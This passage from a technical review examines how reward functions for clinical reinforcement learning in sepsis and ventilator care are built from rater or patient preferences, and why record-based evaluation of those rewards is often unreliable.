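The predicted share of raters who prefer each course depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the predicted split is even. If they differ by 1 point, 73 percent of raters should prefer the course with the higher total, and if they differ by 3 points, 95 percent should. An algorithm adjusts the reward function until these predicted percentages are as close as possible to the raters' choices.

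In a worked example, 100 intensivists compare two patients who both survived, one after four days on a ventilator and the other after eight. If 73 prefer the shorter course, the two outcomes differ by ln(73/27), or about 1 point, so each ventilator day subtracts about 0.25 points. The intensivists then compare two patients who both spent eight days on the ventilator, only one of whom survived. D, the gap between survival and death, depends on how many prefer survival.

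| Share who prefer survival | D in points | Ventilator days that offset one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 28 |
| 100% | no upper limit | no upper limit |

Even when 999 raters in 1,000 prefer survival, the model equates one death with only 28 ventilator days, because it infers the size of the difference from the level of agreement. Almost everyone prefers survival, whether they think a death is as bad as 100 ventilator days or 100,000, so the inferred value depends on the few raters who misread the question.

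Raters are more likely to disagree about choices that involve risk. Suppose they must again choose between waiting and removing the ventilator now, which saves two days but raises the risk of death from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. If 60 percent choose early removal, its advantage is ln(60/40), or 0.41 points. Two days are worth 0.5 points, so 0.5 − 0.005D = 0.41 and D is about 19 points, or 76 ventilator days. If 55 percent choose early removal, D is about 240 ventilator days. With 100 raters, the standard error of the percentage is about 5 points, so chance alone could easily change the estimate of D threefold.

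### The standard gamble

Health economists often use the standard gamble, which asks each person about risk and does not rely on disagreement between people. A person imagines living in a certain state of health, such as severe disability. They choose between that state for certain and a gamble that gives them full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the person finds the two options equally good. If full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0, then

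value of the state = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Someone who is undecided at p = 0.8 would accept a 20 percent risk of death to escape the disability, so the disability is worth 0.8, or 80 points on a scale where full recovery is worth 100. This value could settle the earlier comparison between one treatment with a 70 percent chance of full recovery and a 30 percent risk of death, and another with a 50 percent chance of full recovery, 30 percent of severe disability and 20 percent of death. For this person, the second treatment is worth 74 points and the first 70. For someone who values the disability at 50 points, the second is worth 65, so the first is better.

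Some people consider certain states worse than death. For such a state, the interviewer offers them a choice between certain death and a gamble that leads to either full health or the state in question. If they find the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 20 percent, the value of the state is −0.2/0.8, or −0.25, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

To set D for the ventilator example, an interviewer could similarly ask people for the largest added risk of death they would accept to avoid two more days on the ventilator. An answer of 0.5 percentage points implies a D of 400 ventilator days, and an answer of 0.1 implies 2,000. People who dislike gambling will accept less risk, so their answers may overstate how bad they think death is compared with ventilator days.

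### Intensivists' preferences in VentPilot

On October 1, 2026, Lee and colleagues published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. The system learns from patient records and intensivists' preferences to recommend ventilator settings. In the Nonalgorithmic commentary *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac summarizes the results but does not explain how the researchers collected the preferences or used them in the reward.

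The study included 4,296 adults. Lee and colleagues used data from 3,002 of them to develop VentPilot, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for internal validation, and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation. In a weighted comparison of past patients, those whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul validation group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group.

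These gains are associations, because no one assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. Nonalgorithmic points out that doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage. Much the same problem weakens the AI Clinician's results. The larger gain also comes from the smaller group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation.

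Fitted Q-evaluation also estimated a higher return for VentPilot than for the clinicians under the study's own reward. Both results compare VentPilot with ordinary care, so neither shows whether adding intensivists' preferences improved the system. Testing that would require a comparison with a version trained without those preferences.

### A language model as the rater

Collecting human comparisons for thousands of patients is expensive. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Feng and colleagues introduce CN-PR, a method that uses a language model's ratings instead. At the end of a hospital stay, clinicians write a discharge summary describing the patient's illness, treatment and recovery. The language model GPT-OSS-120B read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5.

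| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline |
| 2 | Death after a prolonged or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe unresolved complications |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with a good recovery |

The language model scored each patient separately. The researchers then paired patients and treated the one with the higher score as preferred. They used a modified Bradley-Terry model to train a neural network that assigns a reward to each four-hour step, based on 48 features of the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. Pairs had more influence if their scores were further apart or if the language model rated their summaries as more relevant to sepsis treatment. The final data set had 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV.

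The scale already contains judgments about how bad death is. For pairs with equally relevant summaries, training gives the difference between 1 (rapid death) and 3 (survival with severe complications) the same weight as the difference between 3 and 5 (good recovery). The scale also ranks a prolonged death above a rapid one, although some patients and families would prefer a rapid death.

The network takes only features and doses as input, so death has no separate reward. Its inputs cover at most 72 hours of each stay, from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after. The summaries also describe later events, so a complication in the third week can lower the score for treatment in the first three days.

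Another problem arises after training, when Tan and colleagues clip extreme rewards and then apply tanh to each step, limiting rewards to between −1 and 1. This keeps single steps in order but can change which of two whole courses of treatment has the higher total. Suppose one course has a disastrous step worth −3 and an ordinary step worth 0, while another has two bad steps worth −1.4 each. The totals are −3.0 and −2.8, so the course with the disaster scores lower. Applying tanh alone changes the totals to −1.0 and −1.8, and that course now scores higher. A reward based on sensible comparisons can therefore end up giving too little weight to rare, very bad events.

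On test patients, average rewards rose with the language model's scores (rank correlation 0.63). The researchers also compared their reward with one based only on mortality by measuring how each patient's total reward correlated with several outcomes. Organ support-free days are the days in the first week when a patient is alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or renal replacement therapy.

| Outcome | Correlation with CN-PR reward | Correlation with mortality reward |
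|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Organ support-free days | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Average vasopressor dose | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The discharge score uses where a patient goes after the hospital to estimate how well they have recovered. It correlates with the CN-PR reward partly because the language model read summaries that include the discharge destination.

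Tan and colleagues then trained one policy on each reward with the same algorithm and measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations. An increase of one standard deviation in the distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.84 fewer organ support-free days and about 62 percent higher odds of death. For the policy trained on mortality, the same increase was associated with about 65 percent higher odds of death. They conclude that CN-PR does about as well on mortality and is more closely associated with recovery and lighter treatment.

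The association with recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. The CN-PR policy favors minimal treatment for less severely ill patients. Giving such a patient vasopressors departs from the policy and, by definition, also reduces the patient's organ support-free days. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for whether they later got worse and needed more treatment. The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, with smaller effects, but that analysis has the same weakness. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

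Confounding can also affect the reward. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the learned reward falls as doses rise, perhaps only because doctors gave high doses to patients who were getting worse. Comparing two different patients cannot rule this out, even if every rater agrees about who did better.

### Weights from each patient's answers

Zhong and Wang's method, APP-RL, gives each patient a separate reward function. Patients answer a questionnaire, for example by rating how important certain activities are to them. A statistical model uses the answers to estimate a hidden preference, H, which determines how much effectiveness counts compared with side effects:

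reward = Φ(H) × F + [1 − Φ(H)] × S

F measures effectiveness and S measures side effects, both scored so that higher is better. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts H into a weight between 0 and 1. If Φ(H) is 0.75, effectiveness counts three times as much as side effects.

In an invented epilepsy example, drug A scores 0.9 for seizure control and 0.4 for side effects, while drug B scores 0.6 and 0.8, with higher scores being better. If a patient puts a weight of 0.7 on seizure control and the rest on side effects, A scores 0.75 overall and B scores 0.66. If the weight on seizure control is 0.4, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.72. A is the better choice when that weight is above about 0.57, and B is better below it.

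Zhong and Wang extend work by Butler and colleagues, which used patients' yes-or-no answers to make a single choice between two treatments. APP-RL allows more answer categories, more treatments and several decisions, and patients can answer again before each decision. The algorithm fits a decision tree for the last decision first, then works backward, so each earlier choice takes the best later ones into account.

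The weights are meaningful only for the scales used to score the outcomes. If a designer scored side effects from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, drug A would score 1.83 and drug B 2.82 for the patient with a weight of 0.7 on seizure control, and the recommendation would change even though the patient's answers had not. A standard gamble avoids this problem because each answer is already a trade-off against a risk of death, whereas a rating of how important driving is doesn't show what the patient would give up for it.

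So far, Zhong and Wang have tested APP-RL only in simulations. It would be easier to use for chronic diseases than in intensive care, where many patients are too sedated or confused to answer questions. Family members could answer for them, or researchers could ask former patients. But asking former patients would leave out those who died.

### When patients and clinicians disagree

If researchers ask both groups, they have to decide whose answers count for more. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, study this problem in a simulation. A language model converts two descriptions, one aimed at the community and one at physicians, into lists of numbers. A small neural network turns these into a score for each group, and a single weight, alpha, combines the two scores into a prediction. PiPrO predicts a clinical outcome rather than recommending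 a series of treatments, but a reward based on both groups' preferences would need a similar weight.

Suppose the community's score is 0.8 and the physicians' score is 0.4. The combined score is 0.6 if both count equally, but falls to 0.5 if the community's weight is reduced to a quarter.

The algorithm learns alpha from simulated feedback. The community's feedback is plentiful but noisy, while the physicians' is scarce but biased. Alpha moved toward the physicians as the researchers added noise to the community's feedback, and toward the community as they added bias to the physicians' feedback. The method therefore responded sensibly to errors the researchers introduced.

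With real people, it is much harder to tell an error from a difference in values. Patients may give varied answers because they want different things. An algorithm that treats this variation as noise would give patients less influence when individual preferences matter most. An apparent bias in physicians' answers could likewise be a considered view about risk. PiPrO uses one alpha for everyone, so it cannot give more weight to patients on questions about disability and to physicians on questions about drug effects. Templin and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate the method with real community input.

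They also describe methods that leave more of the disagreement open. In one, software agents for the doctor and the patient exchange offers until they reach a treatment plan that both accept. In another, an algorithm presents every treatment whose expected reward is close to the best, and the patient and clinician choose among them. The cutoff for "close" works like the tolerance in a lexicographic ordering. Templin and colleagues note that this method can't offer a treatment below the cutoff, even to a patient who would accept the added risk.

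### Objections to relying on answers

Answers can change with the wording of a question. People tend to find a treatment more attractive when they hear that 985 of 1,000 patients survive than when they hear that 15 die, although the risk is the same. Interviewers can ask the question both ways and treat the difference between the answers as a measure of uncertainty. If the answers imply a D between 100 and 300 ventilator days, that uncertainty does not affect a decision that would change only if D reached 400.

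The statistical model in APP-RL allows for random inconsistency in a patient's answers, but it would not detect wording that shifts all answers in the same direction. PiPrO's simulation includes a deliberate bias in the physicians' feedback. This tests how the algorithm responds to bias but does not measure how much bias real questions produce. CN-PR uses settings that make the language model's output as repeatable as possible, but a differently worded scale could still produce different scores.

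Rare catastrophes are harder to ask about, because few people have ever weighed a risk of 1 in 1,000 against a day on a ventilator. The questionnaire's format can even determine the answer. If it offers risks only in steps of 1 percentage point, the smallest added risk that a person can accept to save two ventilator days implies a D of 200. Anyone who refuses that risk has a D above 200, but the answer does not show whether it is 300 or 30,000.

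Designers can make the question easier by asking only what a decision requires. In the ventilator example, they would ask whether one death is worse than 400 ventilator days. One answer is enough for a single decision, but a policy for patients at many levels of risk needs more than one.

APP-RL's main examples concern pain relief, seizures and side effects that patients may know from experience, rather than rare risks. CN-PR includes deaths, but nobody is asked to choose between different risks of death. Its language model is given only what happened to each patient, so its output cannot show how large a risk a clinician or patient would have accepted beforehand.

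Knowing the outcome can also distort judgments about treatment. Suppose two similar patients come off the ventilator early, each with a 1.5 percent risk of death, and one dies. A rater who knows this may call the decision a mistake for the patient who died and sensible for the other. Researchers can prevent this by showing raters only what was known at the time of the decision. Raters who are asked how good an outcome was do have to know it, but good and bad luck should largely average out over many patients.

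CN-PR uses the second kind of question and rewards individual treatments based on the answers. Its scale first separates patients who died from those who survived. The three clinicians who checked the scores used the same summaries and scale as the language model, so their agreement with it cannot show whether knowing the outcome affected the ratings.

A further objection is that a language model's ranking is not a clinician's ranking. CN-PR addresses this by comparing the language model's scores with those of the three clinicians, who independently scored 150 summaries. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The language model's scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 98.9 percent of the time.

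The last figure is weaker evidence than the kappa, because a rule that gave every patient who died a 2 and every survivor a 4 would always be within one point if clinicians followed the scale. In a hypothetical group in which clinicians gave 5 percent of patients a 1, 12 percent a 2, 10 percent a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 33 percent a 5, that rule would reach a kappa of only about 0.75. The language model therefore probably captured much of what clinicians saw in the summaries beyond survival. But the check did not include patients, and a patient who considers some disabilities worse than death might rank an outcome scored 3 below one scored 2.

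## Do the chosen values change treatment, and can records show which are better?

The source of the reward values matters to patients only if different values lead to different treatment. Researchers can check this by changing the reward, keeping the patients and the algorithm the same, and comparing what the learned policies recommend, as a few have done for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. The recommendations change, sometimes a lot, but it is much harder to tell from records which reward leads to better care.

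### Changing only the reward

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) compares two rewards on 20,496 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Both include the AI Clinician's +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. The second also subtracts 1 point for each mmHg that mean blood pressure is below 65 in a four-hour window. A window at 55 mmHg therefore lowers the reward by 10 points before discounting, as much as a 5-percentage-point rise in the risk of death would.

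The table shows how often each policy recommended certain doses for test patients with low blood pressure.

| Recommended dose | Survival reward | Survival and blood-pressure reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08 to 0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20 to 0.45 | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor, above 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The policy trained on survival alone also chose the highest fluid dose 48 percent of the time. The other policy chose vasopressor doses above 0.20 more often, but by subtraction it also gave less than 0.08 or nothing in about 50 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the survival policy. Drudi and colleagues' description of it as more aggressive with vasopressors is therefore only partly true.

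The blood-pressure term has a small effect on the average score. It lowered the upper confidence bound on the doctors' score from 56.4 to 54.6, which is equivalent to about 1 percentage point of mortality. The term can still change many doses because the whole penalty falls on patients with low blood pressure.

Some of the change may not come from the reward, since Gottesman and colleagues found that different random starting points alone can change most treatment choices. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) examined this problem more widely in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Their baseline reward, like that of Peng and colleagues, was the fall in the log-odds of death, here within 30 days. They compared it with long-term rewards that combined different proportions of survival time and the SOFA score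 at the end of the stay. In separate tests, they varied the length of the time steps, the network that summarizes a patient's history, whether that history includes past treatment, and the random starting point for training.

The learned policy was sensitive to all of these choices, even the random numbers. A fair comparison of two rewards therefore needs several training runs with each, to show whether policies trained on different rewards differ more than policies trained on the same reward. Drudi and colleagues report only one policy for each reward.

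### Five rewards in a simulated patient

A simulator lets researchers try each policy instead of estimating its results from past care. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, built one from MIMIC-IV records of ventilated patients. The policy sets the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's breathing rate. To predict the next hour, the simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in the records, keeps those in which doctors chose the same settings, and uses what happened next. A run ends when the patient has spent six hours in a row meeting the criteria for removing the breathing tube, after 120 hours, or when the policy chooses settings that doctors never used for similar patients.

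The standard reward gives up to 1 point per hour for vital signs within range and subtracts 1 point for each hour that passes. It also subtracts points for abrupt changes in vital signs or settings. The final reward is 10 points for meeting the criteria and −10 for failing to meet them, and settings without precedent subtract another 10. Of the four alternatives, one drops the penalty for abrupt changes in settings, one drops all the rewards and penalties for vital signs and settings, one raises the final ±10 to ±100, and one removes the final reward.

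The next table gives the average time until the sickest test patients met the criteria. NFQ, CQL and DQN, three of the seven algorithms in the study, all estimate Q with a neural network.

| Change to the reward | Algorithm | Hours with standard reward | Hours with changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for abrupt changes in settings | NFQ | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| No rewards or penalties for vital signs and settings | CQL | 17.2 | 16.2 |
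| Final reward of ±100 | DQN | 16.8 | 16.0 |

These differences are an hour or less. Chang and Kuo report larger ones for CQL (19.9 to 16.2 hours) and DQN (17.2 to 16.0 hours), but their starting figures do not match their main results for the standard reward and may come from the version without a final reward.

The values probably matter little here because the terms of the reward rarely conflict. The hourly points and the criteria depend on largely the same vital signs, so a policy that pursues one aim also serves the other. The simulation also leaves out death. In the earlier ventilator example, the aims conflicted and the best choice depended on D.

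When the final reward was raised to ±100, several algorithms got patients to the criteria sooner, but they chose settings without precedent more often and fewer patients met the criteria at all. One possible reason is that the separate penalty for such settings stayed at 10, so it fell from half the gap between the rewards for success and failure to a twentieth.

The average time is also misleading when success rates differ, because it seems to include only patients who met the criteria. On data from other hospitals, one algorithm had the shortest average time, 13.6 hours, although only 7 percent of its patients met the criteria.

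The simulator's comparison with doctors deserves little weight. Among the sickest test patients, 39 percent met the criteria under a policy meant to represent the doctors, compared with 92 percent under an algorithm trained only to imitate doctors. An imitator should not do so much better than the people it copies. Chang and Kuo's simulated doctors may draw their settings at random from the range in the records, while the imitator picks the most likely setting each time. The simulator is also based on 368,169 recorded transitions, a tiny fraction of the roughly 50 trillion possible observations.

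### Scores in different units

Records provide no common scale for comparing rewards. Most studies score each policy by the reward that trained it, so scores based on different rewards cannot be compared directly.

Drudi and colleagues conclude that the blood-pressure reward produced the better policy, because the lower confidence bound on its value was 88.6, compared with 86.0 for the survival policy. They find this impressive because the blood-pressure score includes an extra penalty. But the order of the scores is a reason to doubt them. If both were exact values, the blood-pressure policy would score at least 88.6 on survival alone, since the penalty can only subtract points. The survival policy is supposed to be the best possible for survival alone, so it could not score only 86.0.

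The survival policy is the best only within the model the researchers built from their training data, and both numbers are lower bounds rather than direct estimates. Errors in the model, chance, or a difference in confidence interval width could explain the result. The blood-pressure policy could also be better for survival in real patients, because a signal at every step may make a policy less sensitive to errors in the model. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have been a fairer test.

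Converting scores to mortality does not remove this problem. Yu and Huang's mortality estimates for policies trained on seven rewards follow the policies' returns almost exactly. The policy with the lowest estimated mortality has a return of 0.23, and the one with the highest has a return of −0.18. They give only one return for clinicians, −0.03, which suggests that they may have scored all seven policies with a single reward. That would put the returns in the same units, but it would favor any policy trained on a similar reward. The comparison in *medR* has the same weakness.

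### Scoring a policy under several rewards

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used several rewards to judge each policy. They studied 1,118 admissions of ventilated Covid-19 patients from a Dutch database. Every hour, a policy chooses the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The intermediate reward depends on how well the lungs take up oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. The final reward covers death, length of stay and where the patient goes after discharge.

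The researchers did not know how much each part should count, so they trained models with six weightings, with factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Combining these with many model designs and training settings gave 69,120 models. Each model produced two policies, one that always chose the option with the highest Q and one that could move each setting by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation. The researchers then scored those policies under the five weightings not used to train them, and 44 percent failed.

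To see what this test can detect, suppose a policy gains 2 points over doctors on the intermediate reward but loses 0.5 on the final one, and the factor w multiplies the final reward.

advantage over doctors = 2 − 0.5w

The advantage is 1.9 points with a factor of 0.25, zero with a factor of 4, and −2 points with a factor of 8. A policy that is better than doctors on both parts would pass under every weighting. With exact estimates, the test therefore rejects policies whose merit depends on the disputed weight. It does not determine the right weight, and it may reject the policy that is best under a weight someone has good reasons to prefer.

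The estimates were rough. About 335 admissions were available for testing, so some of the 138,240 policies must have looked good by chance. Rescoring the policies under other weightings would not reliably reveal which ones, because the test patients stayed the same. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that overfitting could also explain the failures, so the 44 percent does not measure the effect of the weights alone. It also describes changes in scores, not in recommended ventilator settings. One model that passed both rounds still had an unexplained bias against one combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found only by inspecting the model's values.

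### Judging every policy by deaths

Deaths provide a common scale, but they bring back the noise of rare events and the small effective samples of importance weighting.

The confidence interval for survival under Sun and Tang's four-hour policy was about 2.1 percentage points either way. If a second reward produced a policy with an equally wide interval that depended on different patients, the difference between the two policies would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. Only 5.9 percent of the patients in those data died, so one policy could prevent almost half of all deaths without the data showing a clear difference between the two.

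*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, shows that the estimates can be badly wrong. Luo used the AI Clinician's sepsis task with three rewards. The first is the AI Clinician's own, and the second is Raghu and colleagues' reward based on SOFA and lactate. The third subtracts a rescaled National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which grades vital signs, at every step, and subtracts another point for death. Luo tested four reinforcement learning algorithms, a model that imitated doctors, and five simple policies that ignored the patient's condition. Testing every combination of reward and policy with nine measures, 13 patient groups and five random seeds took 17,550 evaluations.

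The apparent winner depended on the reward. Among the reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN won most often under NEWS2 and CQL under the survival reward. Under the SOFA reward, the imitation model won more often than any reinforcement learning algorithm. The simple policies also won some comparisons, although a sensible evaluation should not rank them above doctors. The next table gives importance-weighted estimates for four of these simple policies, calculated after Luo adjusted the model of doctors' choices to make its probabilities more accurate. Higher scores are better.

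| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA and lactate reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give either drug | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.57 |
| Always give the highest doses | −90.5 | −9.4 | −4.60 |
| Choose doses at random | 86.0 | 14.3 | −4.47 |
| Draw doses at doctors' overall frequencies | 86.9 | 16.4 | −3.78 |
| Doctors' actual care | 61.5 | 9.5 | −4.39 |

Under the survival reward, choosing doses at random scores 86.0. Before discounting, that corresponds to a mortality of 7 percent, compared with 19 percent for the doctors. The AI Clinician and the policies from Drudi and colleagues had similar scores. These scores come from different test patients, but a score in the eighties is not enough to show that a policy is good.

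Another common method, the doubly robust estimator, combines importance weights with a learned Q-function and should be accurate if either is correct. For the same simple policies under the survival reward, it gave values between −0.9 and −0.4, which correspond to a mortality of about 50 percent. Two standard methods therefore give very different estimates of mortality under random dosing, 7 percent and about 50 percent.

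The choice of reward affects how well evaluation works. Under the survival and SOFA rewards, Luo found that large errors in the learned Q-function clustered around 100 and 15, the sizes of the final rewards, apparently because the estimates did not predict who would live. Errors under NEWS2 showed no such cluster, which Luo attributes to its smoother rewards. A smooth reward may therefore be easier to evaluate without being closer to what patients want.

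Luo also found that CQL did better than the imitation model in some patient groups and suggests that reinforcement learning may help particular patients. But the groups depend partly on how a patient's NEWS2 score changed over time, which doctors do not yet know when they choose a dose.

Even perfect estimates of mortality would not settle which reward is better, because judging policies by deaths assumes that survival is the right goal, which supporters of other rewards dispute. Researchers could still use records to estimate several outcomes separately under each policy, such as deaths, ventilator days and severe disability. Readers could then decide how much weight to give each outcome.

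### Treatments matched with later measurements

Many comparisons of sepsis rewards may also rest on faulty data. In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shengpu Tang, a co-author of the time-step study, and three colleagues examined papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis. According to an Emory University news release, they found that about 80 percent of the papers, including some of their own, matched treatments with measurements in the wrong order.

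The error comes from dividing records into time windows. Researchers summarize a patient's measurements over each window and pair the summary with the treatment given in that window. The summary includes measurements up to the end of the window, but doctors may have started the treatment hours earlier. The algorithm then treats the summary as the reason for the treatment, even though the treatment had already affected some of the measurements in it.

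In an invented example, a patient has a mean blood pressure of 58 mmHg. A doctor starts norepinephrine one hour into the second window, and the pressure rises to 70 mmHg for the remaining three hours.

| Window | Average blood pressure | Treatment in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | none |
| 2 | 67 | norepinephrine |
| 3 | 70 | norepinephrine |

With the faulty pairing, a patient at 58 mmHg appears to receive nothing and improve by 9, while a patient at 67 appears to receive norepinephrine and improve by only 3. An algorithm would learn that withholding the drug works better. The correct pairing matches the average from window 1 with the treatment in window 2, so the algorithm would attribute the 9 mmHg rise to the drug.

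According to an Emory University release, policies learned from misaligned data would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, these policies left mortality unchanged, while policies learned from correctly aligned data lowered it by 8 to 10 percent. It is unclear from the release whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points, and no one has tested the policies in patients. Evaluating a policy on data with the same misalignment hides the error and can make a faulty policy look good.

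The misalignment could change whether a reward for physiology or a reward for survival appears better. In the example, a reward of 1 point for each mmHg of improvement would credit the wrong treatment with 9 points. A reward for survival is less directly affected because averaging does not change whether the patient lived, but the algorithm still learns from the wrong pairs of states and treatments. Drudi and colleagues averaged measurements within four-hour windows and describe no step to exclude those taken after treatment began, so someone should repeat their comparison with aligned data.

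Lu and colleagues had dealt with the problem in 2020 by ending a window whenever doctors gave a treatment partway through it and moving later measurements into the next window. They described this precaution as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary. Tang and colleagues' remedy is simpler because it only shifts the treatments by one step, but a doctor who acts late in a window has seen measurements that the paired state does not contain. Shorter windows reduce this gap. Sun and Tang found the best and most stable overall results with steps of one or two hours, although the pattern varied with other design choices.

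Dividing records into fixed time windows can cause problems even when the events are in the right order. Doctors make decisions at irregular times, and forcing those decisions into equal intervals can produce a policy that works only on that schedule. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, studied this problem with a navigation task and a diabetes simulator. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, concludes that standard evaluation cannot detect this weakness if the test records have the same artificial intervals.

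### Keeping only rewards that records can judge

One response is to exclude rewards whose policies differ too much from past care to be evaluated. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) call a reward admissible if it passes two tests. Like most inverse reinforcement learning methods, theirs assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For policies close enough to past care, researchers can use records to estimate each feature's expected total, such as days on a ventilator.

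The first test, consistency, requires the learned policy's value to be close to the doctors' value under the same reward:

doctors' value / (1 + ε) ≤ policy's value ≤ doctors' value / (1 − ε)

Here ε is a tolerance that the designer chooses. For example, the AI Clinician's estimate for doctors was 56.9, so with ε at 0.2 a learned policy's value would have to lie between 47.4 and 71.1. The learned policy's reported value of 84.5 would fail. Prasad and colleagues set an upper limit as well as a lower one because a large departure from past care is more likely to mean that the designer left out something important than that the algorithm found a breakthrough.

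The second test, evaluability, requires a sufficiently precise estimate of the policy's value. The lower confidence bound must be at least 1 − Δ times the estimate, where Δ is another tolerance. With Δ at 0.1, an estimate of 60 needs a lower bound of at least 54. If a designer's proposed weights fail either test, the algorithm looks for the closest weights that pass both.

Prasad and colleagues illustrated the tests with a simulated agent whose goal was the top-right corner of a map. They generated 1,000 paths from an expert who knew the goal but sometimes moved left by mistake. Half of the candidate rewards passed with a loose tolerance on consistency, but only the one the expert was pursuing passed with a tight tolerance. Tightening the tolerance on evaluability had the same effect.

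That result is reassuring if past experts pursued the right goal, but it also shows how the restriction can rule out better rewards. If most doctors give too much fluid, a reward that favors much less may fail the evaluability test because its policy differs too much from theirs. Strict tolerances protect patients from untested policies but also prevent large improvements. The test is also biased, because policies that moved left were easier to evaluate than those that moved down only because the expert's mistakes had produced more data about moving left. A common error in past care could likewise help a reward pass.

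The consistency test can also be too weak when deaths are rare. Another worked example uses the doctors who removed the ventilator early in 80 percent of patients. Their patients averaged 8.4 days on the ventilator, and 1.4 percent died. Suppose survival earns D points, death earns nothing and each ventilator day subtracts 1 point.

| D | Doctors' average total | Best policy | Its average total | Difference |
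|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.2 | always remove early | 21.6 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 977.6 | always wait | 980.0 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 98,591.6 | always wait | 98,990.0 | 0.4% |

All three rewards would pass with ε as small as 0.05, although the first leads to the opposite treatment from the other two. Even a policy that never removes the ventilator early counts as consistent with doctors who remove it early in four out of five patients. The totals are close because nearly everyone survives under every policy.

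The percentage difference between the totals also depends on where the designer places zero. If survival earned nothing and death subtracted 100,000, the last row's totals would be −1,408 and −1,010, which differ by 28 percent, but the best policy would be the same. A designer concerned about catastrophes could compare the policies' expected deaths and recommended treatments instead of relying on the total score.

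### Shared benchmarks and prospective trials

Chang and Kuo argue that differences in rewards, training and evaluation prevent fair comparisons between ventilation studies. They have published their simulator's code so that others can test policies under the same conditions. Luo also recommends standard evaluations that include an imitation model and simple policies such as random dosing. Researchers should not use an evaluation to choose between rewards if it ranks random dosing above doctors.

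A useful benchmark for rewards would also need each reward's exact formula and constants, several training runs per reward, and separate results for deaths, treatment burden and other outcomes. Repeated runs would show how much of a difference between rewards comes from chance. Separate results would keep the benchmark's own reward from determining the ranking. A simulator could easily supply all of this, but it could not show that real patients respond the same way.

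No published prospective trial appears to have assigned patients to policies learned from different rewards. Such a trial would remove much of the confounding in records, but it might have to be very large. The policies learned from Yu and Huang's two best rewards had estimated mortalities of 11.3 and 12.2 percent. If these estimates were correct, a trial would need about 20,000 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the best reward with the worst, at 17.2 percent, would need only about 550 patients per group, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a policy with a higher estimated mortality than ordinary care. If doctors could overrule the recommendations, the two groups would receive more similar treatment and the trial would need still more patients.

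## Can decisions reveal what clinicians care about?

Even if records cannot show which reward function leads to better care, they might show which one clinicians already follow. Supporters of IRL rely on this, so they need the reward function to be identifiable, meaning that enough data would single it out from all the others that could have produced the decisions. Data from more patients reduces chance errors but cannot distinguish between two reward functions that lead to exactly the same decisions.

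The ventilator example shows how this can happen. Removing the ventilator early saves two days, worth 1 point each, but adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death, and a death carries a penalty of D. All calculations with this example are illustrative and omit discounting except where noted.

### A clinician who always waits

Suppose a clinician has waited with every such patient. If she knows the risks and always picks the option with the higher expected reward, 0.005D must be at least 2, so D is at least 400. Her decisions set no upper limit on D, because she would wait every time whether D were 500, 5,000 or 5 million. Data from another thousand patients like these would not narrow the range.

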